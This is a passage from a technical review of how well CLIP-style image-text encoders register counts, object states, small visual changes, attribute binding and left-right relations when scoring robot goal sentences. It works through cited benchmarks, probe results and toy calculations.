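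The remaining possibility is that image and text do not line up. One caption embedding of "three" can work for blocks, cups and screws only if going from two to three moves the image embedding in roughly the same direction for each of them. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested this on 46 image encoders using pictures of dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and rendered spheres. Within each kind of picture, they matched every picture of two with a similar picture of three and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then measured the cosine between these differences and their average direction, first within one kind of picture and then across kinds.

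Within one kind of object, the step from two to three was more consistent than chance in all 46 encoders. Across kinds, the direction carried over in only 46.9% of cases. CLIP and SigLIP did better than most, with all their cross-kind comparisons above chance, but the agreement was still weak. The cosine averaged 0.66 within a kind and 0.19 across kinds for CLIP, and 0.74 and 0.31 for SigLIP. Between dots and spheres, the two kinds most like blocks in a bowl, it was about 0.5 for SigLIP and 0.25 for CLIP. On these figures, a single direction for "three" would capture less than a third as much of CLIP's step as a direction fitted to the specific kind of object.

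A handwritten 3 is a shape, not a group of three things, so some of the disagreement is expected. The matched pictures were also only roughly alike, and with dots or spheres the third object again adds colour to the picture. The result is still directly relevant to goal scoring because it suggests that CLIP's image embedding changes in a regular way when a third sphere appears, and that much of this change is specific to spheres.

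A generative model gives a clearer example of a failure to state a count that can be recovered from the image features. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small model to count black stones in pictures of Go boards, but only up to 49. The model had also learned from text alone to count characters up to 99. Its answers were never right on boards with 50 to 99 stones. Yet a probe on its patch features detected every stone, even on boards with up to 120, and the model could often still judge whether a board and a row of characters had the same number of items. The probe checked each patch for a stone and the researchers added up the results, so the patch features may not have contained a total. CLIP also has to compress its patch features into one embedding, which this model does not do.

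The evidence best supports a poor match between image and text, made worse by number words whose embeddings are close together. It counts against the idea that CLIP's image embedding contains nothing about quantity, but it doesn't show exactly how the embedding records the number once the amount of colour no longer indicates it. None of these experiments measured the angle $\theta$ for CLIP directly, and the success of the counting loss cannot settle the matter, because that training can change both encoders at once. The pattern resembles what Koishigarina and colleagues found for colours, where a probe could read the right colour from embeddings even though the captions didn't match them.

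### Three blocks in the bowl

Suppose five blocks lie on a table and a robot is to put three of them in a bowl. Its goal sentence is "three blocks in the bowl", and the score has to be higher after the third placement than after the second. In the earlier notation, the score changes by

$$
s_{3}-s_{2}=(a_3-a_2)+d
$$

where $a_2$ and $a_3$ are the parts of the score that have nothing to do with the number word. A fuller bowl may simply look more like "blocks in the bowl", which raises $a$. Say, with invented figures, that each further block raises $a$ by 0.004 and that the bonus $d$ for having exactly three is 0.001. The score then rises by 0.005 at the third placement, which looks like success. At the fourth placement the robot loses the bonus but gains another 0.004, so the score rises again by 0.003. A robot that maximises this score will go on to fill the bowl.

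The score peaks at three only if $d$ is larger than the amount a fourth block adds to $a$, and larger than any drop in $a$ at the third placement, for instance because the arm now blocks part of the view. Rising scores during the task therefore don't prove that the encoder is counting. A user can check by also scoring the same two frames with "two blocks in the bowl". In the invented example, that score also rises between the second and third placements, by 0.003, though it should fall. The difference between the two rises, 0.002, equals $2d$.

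CLIP has the least trouble with the numbers two and three, but scoring the sentence requires more than the counting that CountBench tests. All five blocks stay in view throughout, so only the number in the bowl changes. An encoder that counted perfectly but ignored the word "in" would give every frame the same score. If the table held exactly three blocks to begin with, it would report success before the robot had moved. Cropping the camera image to the bowl avoids this, because the crop shows two blocks before the third placement and three after it. This works only while no block hides another, and in a deep bowl one may be hidden as soon as the third is added.

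## Tests of object states and small visual changes

Opening a drawer doesn't change which objects are in view or how many there are, so the goal score has to rise because of one detail, the gap behind the drawer front. A cut apple, a loosened lid and a gripper closed beside a block instead of around it pose the same problem. An encoder can miss such a detail for two reasons, which call for different remedies. The detail may cover too few pixels after the software shrinks the camera image to the encoder's input size, or it may be clearly visible in the shrunken image but barely affect the score.

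### A two-centimetre gap in pixels

Suppose the camera image shows a strip of the workspace one metre wide, and the encoder takes images 224 pixels wide, as most of the original CLIP models do. Each pixel then covers about 4.5 mm. Seen from directly above, a drawer that has slid out by 2 cm has moved by

$$
\frac{0.02\ \text{m}}{1\ \text{m}}\times 224\ \text{pixels}\approx 4.5\ \text{pixels}
$$

Most robot cameras view the scene from an angle. If the drawer slides towards a camera that points 30 degrees below the horizontal, its movement in the image shrinks by half ($\sin 30°=0.5$), to about 2.2 pixels.

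The patches are much larger than the gap. In a name such as ViT-B/32, the last number is the patch width in pixels.

| Encoder | Image width (pixels) | Patch width (pixels) | Patch width in the scene | 2 cm gap as a share of the patch width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 224 | 32 | 14.3 cm | 14% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 224 | 16 | 7.1 cm | 28% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 224 | 14 | 6.3 cm | 32% |
| SigLIP 2, standard setup | 256 | 16 | 6.3 cm | 32% |

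The encoder can detect a gap narrower than one of its patches. In ViT-B/32, a patch contains 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, and the network's first layer turns them into a vector of 768. That layer has to discard some information, but it can still keep a 2 cm gap, which appears as a dark line 4.5 pixels wide across a pale drawer front. The image's resolution sets a stricter limit. A 2 mm gap, from a drawer that has not quite latched, is less than half a pixel wide and only slightly darkens the pixels it crosses, so by this estimate it is practically lost before the encoder receives the image.

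The gap also covers very little of the image. Behind a drawer front 40 cm wide, it takes up about 400 of the 50,176 pixels, or 0.8%, and in ViT-B/32 it would typically overlap three or four of the 49 patches. The two frames should therefore have very similar embeddings even if the encoder detects the gap.

Tasks often require this kind of precision. *CLIP feature-based randomized control using images and text* (2024) used Meta-World, a simulator for robot-arm tasks, and counted a drawer task as a success when the handle was within 3 cm of its target. A handle 4 cm from the target fails by 1 cm, which is 2.2 pixels in the one-metre view from above.

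Cropping helps tell the two kinds of failure apart. If the software cuts a region 25 cm wide out of a sharp camera image and enlarges it to 224 pixels, the 2 cm gap becomes 18 pixels wide. If the score now separates the open drawer from the closed one, the gap was probably too small before. If it still doesn't, the encoder fails to register a visible change.

### Whole apples and sliced apples

*Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?* (Newman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes a comparison of this kind. Its dataset, ChangeIt-Frames, contains 25,735 images from 650 videos and shows 44 kinds of object in 96 states, such as whole and sliced apples. It covers only irreversible changes, so it has no open or closed doors. Annotators checked the state and drew a box around the object in 1,736 of the images.

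The model chooses the right description from ten. In the standard version, some of the wrong descriptions give other states of the same object, and the rest are random, such as "dirty shoe". The harder version adds rewordings of the wrong state, such as "an apple that is cut" for a picture of a whole apple. Newman and colleagues count the object as correct if the chosen description names it, and the state as correct only if the description matches exactly. The table gives the percentages for four of the nine models.

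| Model | Object, standard | State, standard | Object, distractors | State, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 91.8 | 61.4 | 92.5 | 40.8 |
| OpenCLIP (ViT-L/14) | 90.6 | 60.4 | 92.5 | 37.3 |
| ALIGN | 91.0 | 62.0 | 91.8 | 40.3 |
| FLAVA | 96.6 | 63.3 | 83.7 | 56.0 |

The 10% expected from random guessing among ten descriptions is a poor baseline for the state scores, because recognising the object rules out most of the options. The standard version has 96 states for 44 objects, so about two options usually remain. When CLIP identified the object correctly, it also identified the state correctly 67% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for guessing between two options. CLIP therefore picks up some information about states, but much less than one might infer from its 61.4% score.

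The lower scores with distractors partly reflect a language problem. An encoder with bag-of-words behaviour would match a picture of melted chocolate to the distractor "chocolate that is not melted" because it contains the word "melted". With distractors, there are also more descriptions of the right object to choose from, so a lucky guess is less likely.

Newman and colleagues then repeated the test on the annotated images, using either the whole image or only the part inside the annotators' box. They added two larger contrastive encoders, OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 and SigLIP. The table shows the percentage of states each model got right.

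| Model | Standard, whole image | Standard, cropped | Distractors, whole image | Distractors, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.5 | 64.2 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| OpenCLIP | 65.3 | 64.2 | 46.6 | 45.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 | 71.0 | 72.6 | 49.4 | 52.0 |
| ALIGN | 71.5 | 70.2 | 50.2 | 54.8 |
| SigLIP | 79.1 | 78.9 | 57.2 | 57.1 |
| FLAVA | 61.4 | 64.3 | 62.0 | 68.6 |

Cropping changed the scores of CLIP and SigLIP by at most 1.3 points. An apple that fills the picture is large enough to resolve, so in most of these errors the state is visible but the score doesn't reflect it. SigLIP did clearly better than CLIP, but with distractors it still chose the wrong description for more than 40% of images.

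The remaining models generate text and choose a description by giving its number. PhysVLM, which had extra training on the physical properties of objects, scored only 33.8% in the standard version. The better of two LLaVA-NeXT models fell from 76.7% in the standard version to 65.6% with distractors, and PaliGemma fell from 71.6% to 24.2%.

Newman and colleagues propose three causes: the models locate the object poorly, their architecture does not bind properties to objects, and their training does not teach the encoders to tell states apart. Their results count against poor location as the main cause, since a hand-drawn box solves that problem but barely helped. The results also weaken the case for binding as a cause. Processing each object separately raised CLIP's binding accuracy on computer-drawn scenes, such as a red cube beside a blue sphere, from 7–31% (depending on the part of the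 dataset) to 94–97%, but it did almost nothing to improve recognition of object states.

Training is therefore the best supported of the three explanations, although the evidence for it is indirect. Newman and colleagues plotted the embeddings in two dimensions using t-SNE and found that captions clustered by object, with different states of the same object very close together. Pictures of bacon in its two states also overlapped, and cropping a picture moved its embedding further than changing the state did. The plots can't establish the researchers' conclusion that the embeddings lack the information needed to separate states, because t-SNE mainly preserves which points are close neighbours and can hide a small but consistent difference. A linear probe would be a better test of whether that information is present.

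Images contain usable information about object states. *Fusing Domain-Specific Content from Large Language Models into Knowledge Graphs* (2024) presents a dedicated state classifier built on ResNet-101, an older image network, that outperformed CLIP, ALIGN and BLIP on every dataset tested.

### CLIP-blind pairs

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) looked for failures by comparing images with each other, without using captions. They searched two large image collections for pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP ViT-L/14 but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. They call these CLIP-blind pairs.

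They then looked for the visible difference in each pair and wrote questions about it, 300 questions for 150 pairs. People answered 95.7% of them correctly. With GPT-4's help, Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine kinds:

- orientation and direction, such as which way a dog faces
- the presence of a specific feature
- state and condition, such as whether the ground is wet
- quantity
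- position and relations
- colour and appearance
- structure and physical characteristics
- text
- the viewpoint of the camera

MMVP-VLM is a separate test for contrastive encoders, with 15 image pairs of each kind and a short description of each image. An encoder passes a pair only if it matches both descriptions correctly. In the published examples, it has to pick the right image for a given description, as it would when scoring a goal. Guessing would pass 25% of the pairs. In the table, EVA-02-CLIP and DFN are newer, larger contrastive encoders than CLIP. All scores are percentages.

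| Encoder | Image width (pixels) | State and condition | Quantity | Position and relations | All nine kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 224 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 19.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 336 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| SigLIP | 224 | 53.3 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 37.8 |
| SigLIP | 384 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 37.0 |
| DFN ViT-H/14 | 224 | 73.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 39.3 |
| DFN ViT-H/14 | 378 | 53.3 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 34.8 |
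| EVA-02-CLIP | 224 | 66.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 33.3 |

Larger images raised CLIP's average by 0.7 points but lowered the averages of SigLIP and DFN, so a lack of pixels does not explain these failures. Larger models and training sets helped with only two kinds of difference, colour and state. The improvement on state is mildly encouraging for goals about doors and drawers, but each kind has so few pairs that a single pair changes its score by 6.7 points. DFN's 20-point drop on states at the higher resolution is therefore a difference of three pairs.

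More recent results are similar. In *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 17.8% for CLIP ViT-L/14 and 39.3% for SigLIP, and they draw no conclusions from scores for individual categories. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) reports no more than 36.3% for SigLIP 2, which therefore showed no visible improvement over SigLIP on this test. In the same paper, retraining CLIP with image-editing data raised its average from 18.5% to 30.4%, but the 33.3-point gain on state and condition comes from only five pairs.

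Tong and colleagues chose these pairs because CLIP ViT-L/14 gave both images similar embeddings, so its score of 19.3% does not measure how often it fails on ordinary pictures. SigLIP may lead partly because they did not use its embeddings to select the pairs.

"Blind" is also too strong a word for a cosine of 0.95. For two image embeddings $\mathbf{x}_1$ and $\mathbf{x}_2$ of length 1,

$$
\|\mathbf{x}_1-\mathbf{x}_2\|=\sqrt{2-2\,\mathbf{x}_1\cdot\mathbf{x}_2}=\sqrt{2-1.9}\approx 0.32
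$$

A text embedding that pointed exactly along this difference would score the two images 0.32 apart, which is large given that a difference of 0.01 already matters in CLIP's training loss. Two very similar image embeddings can therefore get clearly different scores if the caption's embedding points in the right direction.

Robot frames also differ from CLIP-blind pairs. Two frames from a fixed camera, taken before and after a drawer slides out by 2 cm, would probably have very similar DINOv2 embeddings too, so they would not have qualified for the benchmark. It provides good evidence that encoders ignore visible differences, but little evidence about very small ones.

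### Open doors, part-open drawers and missed grasps

No one appears to have published measurements of how the native score changes as a drawer opens by known amounts, or of the score for a gripper that has just missed its object. Cui and colleagues plotted CLIP similarity along real robot recordings, including one of a drawer opening, but only as examples, and they used pictures as the goals. Zhang and colleagues scored frames at 33% and 66% completion, which is closer to the missing measurements, but they used few frames and their score included a correction.

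The nearest direct evidence concerns doors that are either open or closed. Kawaharazuka, Obinata and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic State Recognition with Image-to-Text Retrieval Task of Pre-Trained Vision-Language Model*, wrote several captions for each state, such as "open door" and "closed door", and computed

$$
e=\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}_i
$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}_i$ are the image and caption embeddings as before, and the weight $w_i$ is 1 for an "open" caption and −1 for a "closed" one. The door counts as open if $e$ exceeds a threshold. In a second version, a search algorithm adjusted the weights on 20 images, with three different criteria for what makes a good set. The table gives the percentage correct on 20 other images, where guessing gives 50%.

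| Object | Equal weights | Tuned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lift door | 100 | 95–100 |
| Refrigerator | 85 | 95–100 |
| Room door | 80 | 90 |
| Cabinet | 80 | 85–90 |
| Handbag | 80 | 80–90 |
| Microwave | 50 | 75–90 |
| Glass door | 50 | 70–90 |

With equal weights, CLIP's score classified most of the ordinary doors correctly but was no better than guessing for the microwave and the glass door. This test is also easier than scoring a single goal sentence, such as "the microwave is open", because it includes two corrections that a single-sentence score lacks. Subtracting the "closed" captions cancels the part of the score that depends only on the image ($a$ in the Winoground formula), and the threshold corrects for the bias towards certain captions.

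The tuned weights combine the captions into a single artificial one, $\sum_i w_i\mathbf{y}_i$, which worked much better for the microwave than the plain captions. The image embedding therefore seems to contain the state of the door even when ordinary captions don't detect it. Each of the 20 test images counts for 5 percentage points, so the exact figures are uncertain. A larger test, with 80 images of four kinds of door, showed the same pattern: equal weights scored 74% and tuned weights scored 91% to 96%.

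Equal weights can be enough for a simple routine. In a demonstration in *Robotic Environmental State Recognition with Pre-Trained Vision-Language Models and Black-Box Optimization* (2024), a mobile robot used ImageBind, another encoder that compares images with text, from viewing positions set in advance. It recognized that a refrigerator was open, closed it, confirmed that a cabinet was closed, and left through an open door. In *STATUS Bench*, Ukai and Kurita (2025) report that most open-weight models that generate text performed at chance level on a stricter test of states such as open and closed.

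None of these tests includes a half-open door, and the wording of such a goal also causes problems. For *ArtLang-4D*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed text embeddings for five degrees of opening, from "opened the least" through "opened halfway between its two positions" to "opened the widest". They used FG-CLIP 2, a recent contrastive encoder designed for fine detail, and report that the five phrases separated only after whitening, a step that subtracts the average embedding and rescales the main directions of variation so that the strongest no longer dominate. This suggests that "the drawer is half open" and "the drawer is fully open" are close together as plain text embeddings. The finished system picked the correct caption out of five for 97.5% of the parts tested, but it had learned from captions tagged with the true position of each joint, so this result does not show that CLIP's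 image embedding distinguishes half open from fully open.

How easily a missed grasp can be seen depends heavily on when the camera takes the picture. When the gripper closes, its fingers may hide the point of contact, and a block 1 cm to the side is only 2.2 pixels out of place in the one-metre view. The difference is much larger once the arm has lifted, because the block is either in the air or still on the table. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (2016), the robot first checked whether its fingers had closed completely, a test that can miss small or thin objects. It then took one picture with the arm raised out of view, tried to drop whatever it was holding into the bin, and took another. If the two pictures were the same, the gripper had been empty.

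That check compares raw pixels without an encoder. It shows that a camera can reveal a missed grasp, but no one has tested whether CLIP's score for "the robot is holding the block" would also reveal it.

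## What the embeddings contain and what the score can read

A benchmark score near chance doesn't show whether the embeddings lack the information or the score fails to pick it up. For colours, counts and open doors, the evidence so far suggests that the information is there but the image and text embeddings are poorly matched. An invented example shows how two encoders can each record an arrangement clearly while the score between their embeddings barely changes when the arrangement does.

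### A toy calculation

Suppose a text encoder gave every word a fixed vector and added the vectors. "Block left of bowl" and "bowl left of block" contain the same four words, so they would get the same embedding and the same score with every image.

Real text encoders do process word order, so the two embeddings differ a little. Let $\mathbf{c}$ be the direction of the content that the captions share and $\mathbf{r}$ the direction that records the order, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. With an order component of size 0.1, the two captions are

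$$
\mathbf{y}_1=\sqrt{0.99}\,\mathbf{c}+0.1\,\mathbf{r},\qquad
\mathbf{y}_2=\sqrt{0.99}\,\mathbf{c}-0.1\,\mathbf{r}
$$

where the factor $\sqrt{0.99}$ keeps their length at 1. Two photographs, one with the block on the left and one with the bowl on the left, get embeddings of the same form:

$$
\mathbf{x}_1=\sqrt{0.99}\,\mathbf{c}'+0.1\,\mathbf{q},\qquad
\mathbf{x}_2=\sqrt{0.99}\,\mathbf{c}'-0.1\,\mathbf{q}
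$$

If the order directions $\mathbf{q}$ and $\mathbf{r}$ are at right angles to all the content, the right caption beats the wrong one on the first photograph by

$$
\mathbf{x}_1\cdot\mathbf{y}_1-\mathbf{x}_1\cdot\mathbf{y}_2=2\times0.1\times0.1\times(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{r})
$$

When $\mathbf{q}$ and $\mathbf{r}$ point the same way, the gap is 0.02. At CLIP's largest scaling factor of 100, that makes the right caption about 7.4 times as probable as the wrong one. When the cosine between them is 0.05 (an angle of about 87 degrees), the gap shrinks to 0.001 and the ratio to 1.1. The gap between the two photographs under a single goal sentence is also 0.001.

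A linear probe with a weight vector of length 1 along $\mathbf{q}$ separates the two photographs by 0.2, which is 200 times as much as the goal sentence does.

The sizes in this example are realistic. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) examined ten contrastive encoders, including the original CLIP and three sizes of SigLIP 2. It reports cosines of 0.972 to 0.996 between "left" and "right" captions in public encoders, and an order component of 0.1 corresponds to a cosine of 0.98. The image component is smaller: half the difference between the embeddings of a photograph and its mirror image has a length of about 0.05, which would halve the gap in the example to 0.0005. The cosine between the left-right directions of text and image ranged from −0.07 to 0.08. It was negative in four of the ten encoders, so their captions pointed very slightly the wrong way, though one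 of the four values was practically zero.

### Is the failure unavoidable?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that even a better encoder could not fully line up the two directions, because comparing unit-length vectors by their cosine is itself too limited. They list four conditions for a good embedding space, which should recognise objects, bind attributes to them, represent spatial relations and handle negation. They then try to prove that a space that meets the first condition cannot meet any of the others.

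Their proof for binding starts from object recognition. A picture of a block and a bowl should be more similar to the word "block" than to the word "cup":

$$
\mathbf{x}(\text{block, bowl})\cdot\mathbf{y}(\text{block})>\mathbf{x}(\text{block, bowl})\cdot\mathbf{y}(\text{cup})
$$

From this they derive where the embedding of the two-object picture has to lie. It should be close to the embeddings of a block alone and a bowl alone, and far from those of all other objects. They take the unit vector $\mathbf{x}$ that maximises

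$$
\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{x}(\text{block})+\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{x}(\text{bowl})-\sum_{\text{other objects }k}\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{x}(k)
$$

If the object vectors point evenly in all directions, they add up to roughly zero, and the maximum lies exactly along $\mathbf{x}(\text{block})+\mathbf{x}(\text{bowl})$. The embedding of two objects is then the sum of their separate embeddings, rescaled to length 1, which is the paper's first lemma.

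Next they add colour. A red block should still look mostly like a block, so its embedding is the block's embedding with a small step towards the word "red":

$$
\mathbf{x}(\text{red block})=(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{x}(\text{block})+p\,\mathbf{y}(\text{red})
$$

Here $\delta$ is small and $p$ is the size of the step. If red is equally typical of blocks and bowls, $p$ is the same for both. Adding a blue bowl, with a step of size $p'$ towards "blue", gives a vector proportional to

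$$
(1-\delta)\left[\mathbf{x}(\text{block})+\mathbf{x}(\text{bowl})\right]+p\,\mathbf{y}(\text{red})+p'\,\mathbf{y}(\text{blue})
$$

A picture of a blue block and a red bowl gives the same sum, so the two pictures have identical embeddings. This violates the binding condition, which requires their cosine to be below 1.

The weak point is the first lemma. The condition says only that one similarity must be larger than another, but the lemma picks the embedding for which the total is as large as possible. An embedding slightly off the maximum still satisfies the condition. Call the rescaled sum $\mathbf{s}$, and let $\mathbf{u}$ be a direction at right angles to the word embeddings. Now give the two pictures the embeddings

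$$
\sqrt{0.99}\,\mathbf{s}+0.1\,\mathbf{u}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{0.99}\,\mathbf{s}-0.1\,\mathbf{u}
$$

Every similarity to an object word falls by the same 0.5%, so "block" still scores higher than "cup". The cosine between the two pictures' embeddings is 0.98, so the binding condition also holds. If no direction is entirely free, a smaller component will work, because a finite list of strict inequalities still holds after a small enough change.

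Kang and colleagues consider extra components but draw them at random, and in their simulations the two pictures' embeddings still had a cosine of about 1. These simulations do not test a component that changes sign with the pairing. The condition also forbids only a cosine of exactly 1, so a cosine of about 1 does not violate it.

Their proof for spatial relations has a similar gap. It uses three pictures of the same two objects. The objects have the same position in the frame in the first and second pictures, and the same relation to each other in the first and third. Each picture's embedding consists of the shared content plus a small layout component, $\mathbf{e}_1$, $\mathbf{e}_2$ or $\mathbf{e}_3$. The first picture should be more similar to each of the others than to an unrelated layout, which requires $\mathbf{e}_1\cdot\mathbf{e}_2>0$ and $\mathbf{e}_1\cdot\mathbf{e}_3>0$. They again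 choose the components that maximise similarity to the matching captions and find $\mathbf{e}_1\cdot\mathbf{e}_2=-\mathbf{e}_1\cdot\mathbf{e}_3$, so the two products cannot both be positive.

That result depends on encoding opposite layouts as opposite vectors. If the positions are instead encoded as $\mathbf{v}_1,\mathbf{v}_2$ and the relations as $\mathbf{u}_1,\mathbf{u}_2$, with all four vectors at right angles to each other, the three components can be $\mathbf{v}_1+\mathbf{u}_1$, $\mathbf{v}_1+\mathbf{u}_2$ and $\mathbf{v}_2+\mathbf{u}_1$, and both dot products are positive.

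The argument therefore shows that pure object recognition favours a sum in which the pairing is lost, and that recording the pairing requires an additional component. A component of size 0.1 lowers the similarity to each object by only 0.5%, so the argument doesn't show that a CLIP-like space must fail on relations.

Summing object vectors also weakens the match with each object on a crowded workbench. If the vectors of $k$ objects are at right angles to each other, their rescaled sum has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each, which is 0.71 for two objects and 0.41 for six. Kang and colleagues found that in ordinary photographs, the similarity between a picture and the names of its objects fell as the number of objects rose. Beyond six to eight objects, it was about as low as the similarity between those names and images of random noise.

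They also trained a small network on computer-drawn scenes to score captions from the image and text embeddings. It chose the right preposition for 25.4% of the What'sUp photographs, where chance is 25%. This is consistent with their claim that the embeddings lack the information, but it could also mean that what the network learned from drawings didn't transfer to photographs.

### How embeddings bind colours to shapes

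The probes of Koishigarina and colleagues distinguish the two pairings, both on the scenes of coloured shapes described earlier and on scenes of animals, so the two pairings must have different image embeddings. The table gives the percentage correct on three sets of computer-drawn scenes with two objects each. CLEVR contains the coloured shapes, and the other two sets contain animals with varying colours or backgrounds.

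| Scenes | Choosing between two captions | Probe on image embedding | Probe on text embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 56 | 96 | 100 |
| PUG:SPAR | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| PUG:SPARE | 50 | 95 | 100 |

In PUG:SPAR, the animal on the left is always blue or on grass, and the one on the right is always red or on stone, so a probe could succeed by using position. PUG:SPARE removes this shortcut by shuffling the attributes, and the image probe still reached 95%.

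Guessing among all the colours is too weak a baseline for these probes, because an embedding that only listed the two colours in the scene would let a probe guess between them and score 50%. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues therefore trained encoders to recognise all the attributes without linking them to objects. Probes on those embeddings reached 66% for images and 85% for text. The image result of 96% is far above its control, so CLIP's image embedding contains the binding. The text result is less conclusive, since even an encoder trained to ignore the pairing retained much of it. Applying a linear map to the text embeddings brought them closer to the image embeddings, which is further evidence that both contained the binding but were misaligned.

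Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, studied how the image embedding stores the pairing of properties in an object, such as "red" and "cube" in a red cube. They estimated a vector for each object by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contain it. The sum of two objects' vectors accounted for 75% to 84% of the variation among CLIP's embeddings of two-object scenes, depending on the dataset and averaging method, and for 90% to 92% of the variation among its caption embeddings.

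They could also edit a scene by doing arithmetic on its embedding. For a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere, they subtracted the vector for the red cube and added the one for a green cube. The probes' answers then matched the edited scene in 94% to 98% of cases. A simple probe works because the embedding contains a separate contribution from each object, including its colour.

So far this agrees with the first lemma of Kang and colleagues, but the two accounts differ on what each object's vector contains. If the vector for "red cube" were exactly the vector for "red" plus the vector for "cube", the embedding would not record which color belongs to which object, as in their proof. Uselis and colleagues find that such a sum is a fair approximation but not exact. The probe must be using the remainder to identify the cube, and not the sphere, as red.

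This leftover part is also where image and text fail to match. In CLIP, it follows no simple rule that a small network could learn and apply to every colour and shape, but differs between combinations as if the encoder had memorised each one. Two encoders that memorise separately are unlikely to match on combinations that were rare in training. Both can easily reproduce a plain sum, which may be why the score reflects the objects and the colours but not their pairing.

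Uselis and colleagues also trained pairs of encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes. With enough combinations in the training data, these models correctly bound colours to shapes even in new combinations, and still recognised individual colours and shapes. This contradicts the claim that binding and recognition exclude each other, at least in small synthetic worlds. The successful models combined concepts in a way closer to multiplication than to addition.

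An example with single numbers shows how multiplication helps record which colour belongs to which shape. Let red be 2, blue 1, cube 3 and sphere 1. Adding all four numbers gives 7 both for a red cube and a blue sphere and for a blue cube and a red sphere. Multiplying each colour by its shape and then adding gives $2\times3+1\times1=7$ for the first scene and $1\times3+2\times1=5$ for the second. The rule is the same for every colour and shape, so two encoders can both learn it and produce matching results for pairings absent from both training sets.

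### Left and right in ten encoders

Koishigarina and colleagues left spatial relations out of their study. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou asked the same question about left and right, and distinguished two kinds of failure. In an access failure, the image embedding contains the information, but similarity scores with ordinary captions don't reflect it. In a pooling failure, the patch features contain the information, but the pooled embedding doesn't. Better weights on the image embedding could overcome an access failure, but after a pooling failure, a goal score has to use the patch features.

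Their main tool is a mirror. Flipping a photograph swaps left and right but leaves the objects as they were. For a photograph $I$ and its mirror image $I'$, they split the embedding into two parts:

$$
\mathbf{x}^{+}=\tfrac12\left[\mathbf{x}(I)+\mathbf{x}(I')\right],\qquad
\mathbf{x}^{-}=\tfrac12\left[\mathbf{x}(I)-\mathbf{x}(I')\right]
$$

The first part is the same for both images, and the second changes sign. For any set of weights $\mathbf{w}$,

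$$
\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}(I)-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}(I')=2\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}^{-}
$$

so any linear score that tells a photograph from its mirror image does so entirely through $\mathbf{x}^{-}$. This applies to the native score too.

They tested this on 206 What'sUp photographs in which an object stands to the left or right of a piece of furniture. A probe on the full image embedding correctly distinguished left from right in 65% to 94% of held-out cases, depending on the encoder. A probe on $\mathbf{x}^{-}$ alone did better for every encoder, with 77% to 99% correct. Removing $\mathbf{x}^{+}$ probably helps because it consists mostly of objects and background, which can mislead a probe trained on only about 200 photographs.

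To test the native score, they kept the caption fixed and ranked photographs, as a robot with one goal sentence would. When they compared the two photographs of an object pair, the correct one scored higher 50.2% of the time on average. When they compared a photograph with its mirror image, the figures were 47% to 51%, and none differed reliably from chance.

The mirror comparison needed a correction because some encoders score one version of a photograph higher whatever the caption. The largest SigLIP 2 model scored the original higher than its mirror image in only 35.0% of cases, both with the original caption and with the opposite one. The first result alone would look like a consistent reversal of left and right. Anyone who tests a goal sentence by flipping camera frames should therefore repeat the test with the opposite sentence and compare the results.

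Poor wording could be the cause, since ordinary captions use only a few of the available directions. To test this, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tried 22 ways of phrasing the relation. They also embedded 20,000 captions of everyday photographs and found the 128 directions along which the embeddings varied most, which accounted for about 85% of the variation. They then searched for the best weights that combined those directions, even if no sentence had such an embedding. The table shows the percentage correct for five of the ten encoders, where guessing gives 50%. ConvNeXt-CLIP and RN50-CLIP use convolutional image networks, an older type, instead of transformers.

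| Encoder | Probe, full embedding | Probe, $\mathbf{x}^{-}$ only | Best weights from caption directions | Best of 22 phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67 | 77 | 69 | 52 |
| SigLIP 2 (base) | 70 | 86 | 77 | 49 |
| SigLIP 2 (So400m) | 65 | 94 | 75 | 49 |
| ConvNeXt-CLIP | 94 | 99 | 97 | 48 |
| RN50-CLIP | 82 | 91 | 93 | 51 |

Caption embeddings vary along directions that would separate left from right if combined correctly, but the phrasings people would write do not produce that combination.

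To look for less obvious wordings, they generated a million captions for each encoder. They chose the pair of opposing captions that worked best on half of the objects and tested it on the other half. They had set 65% in advance as the threshold for success. Nine encoders stayed near chance, with medians of 49% to 56% over several splits.

ConvNeXt-CLIP was the exception, with a median of 67.8% over 20 splits and more than 65% on 14 of them. The winning caption began "somewhat a picture of the the blanket lies on the left-hand side", which nobody would think to type as a goal. It also relied on a direction almost at right angles to the one the probe used. A finite search cannot prove that no working caption exists for the other nine, but it suggests that rewording the goal sentence is unlikely to help.

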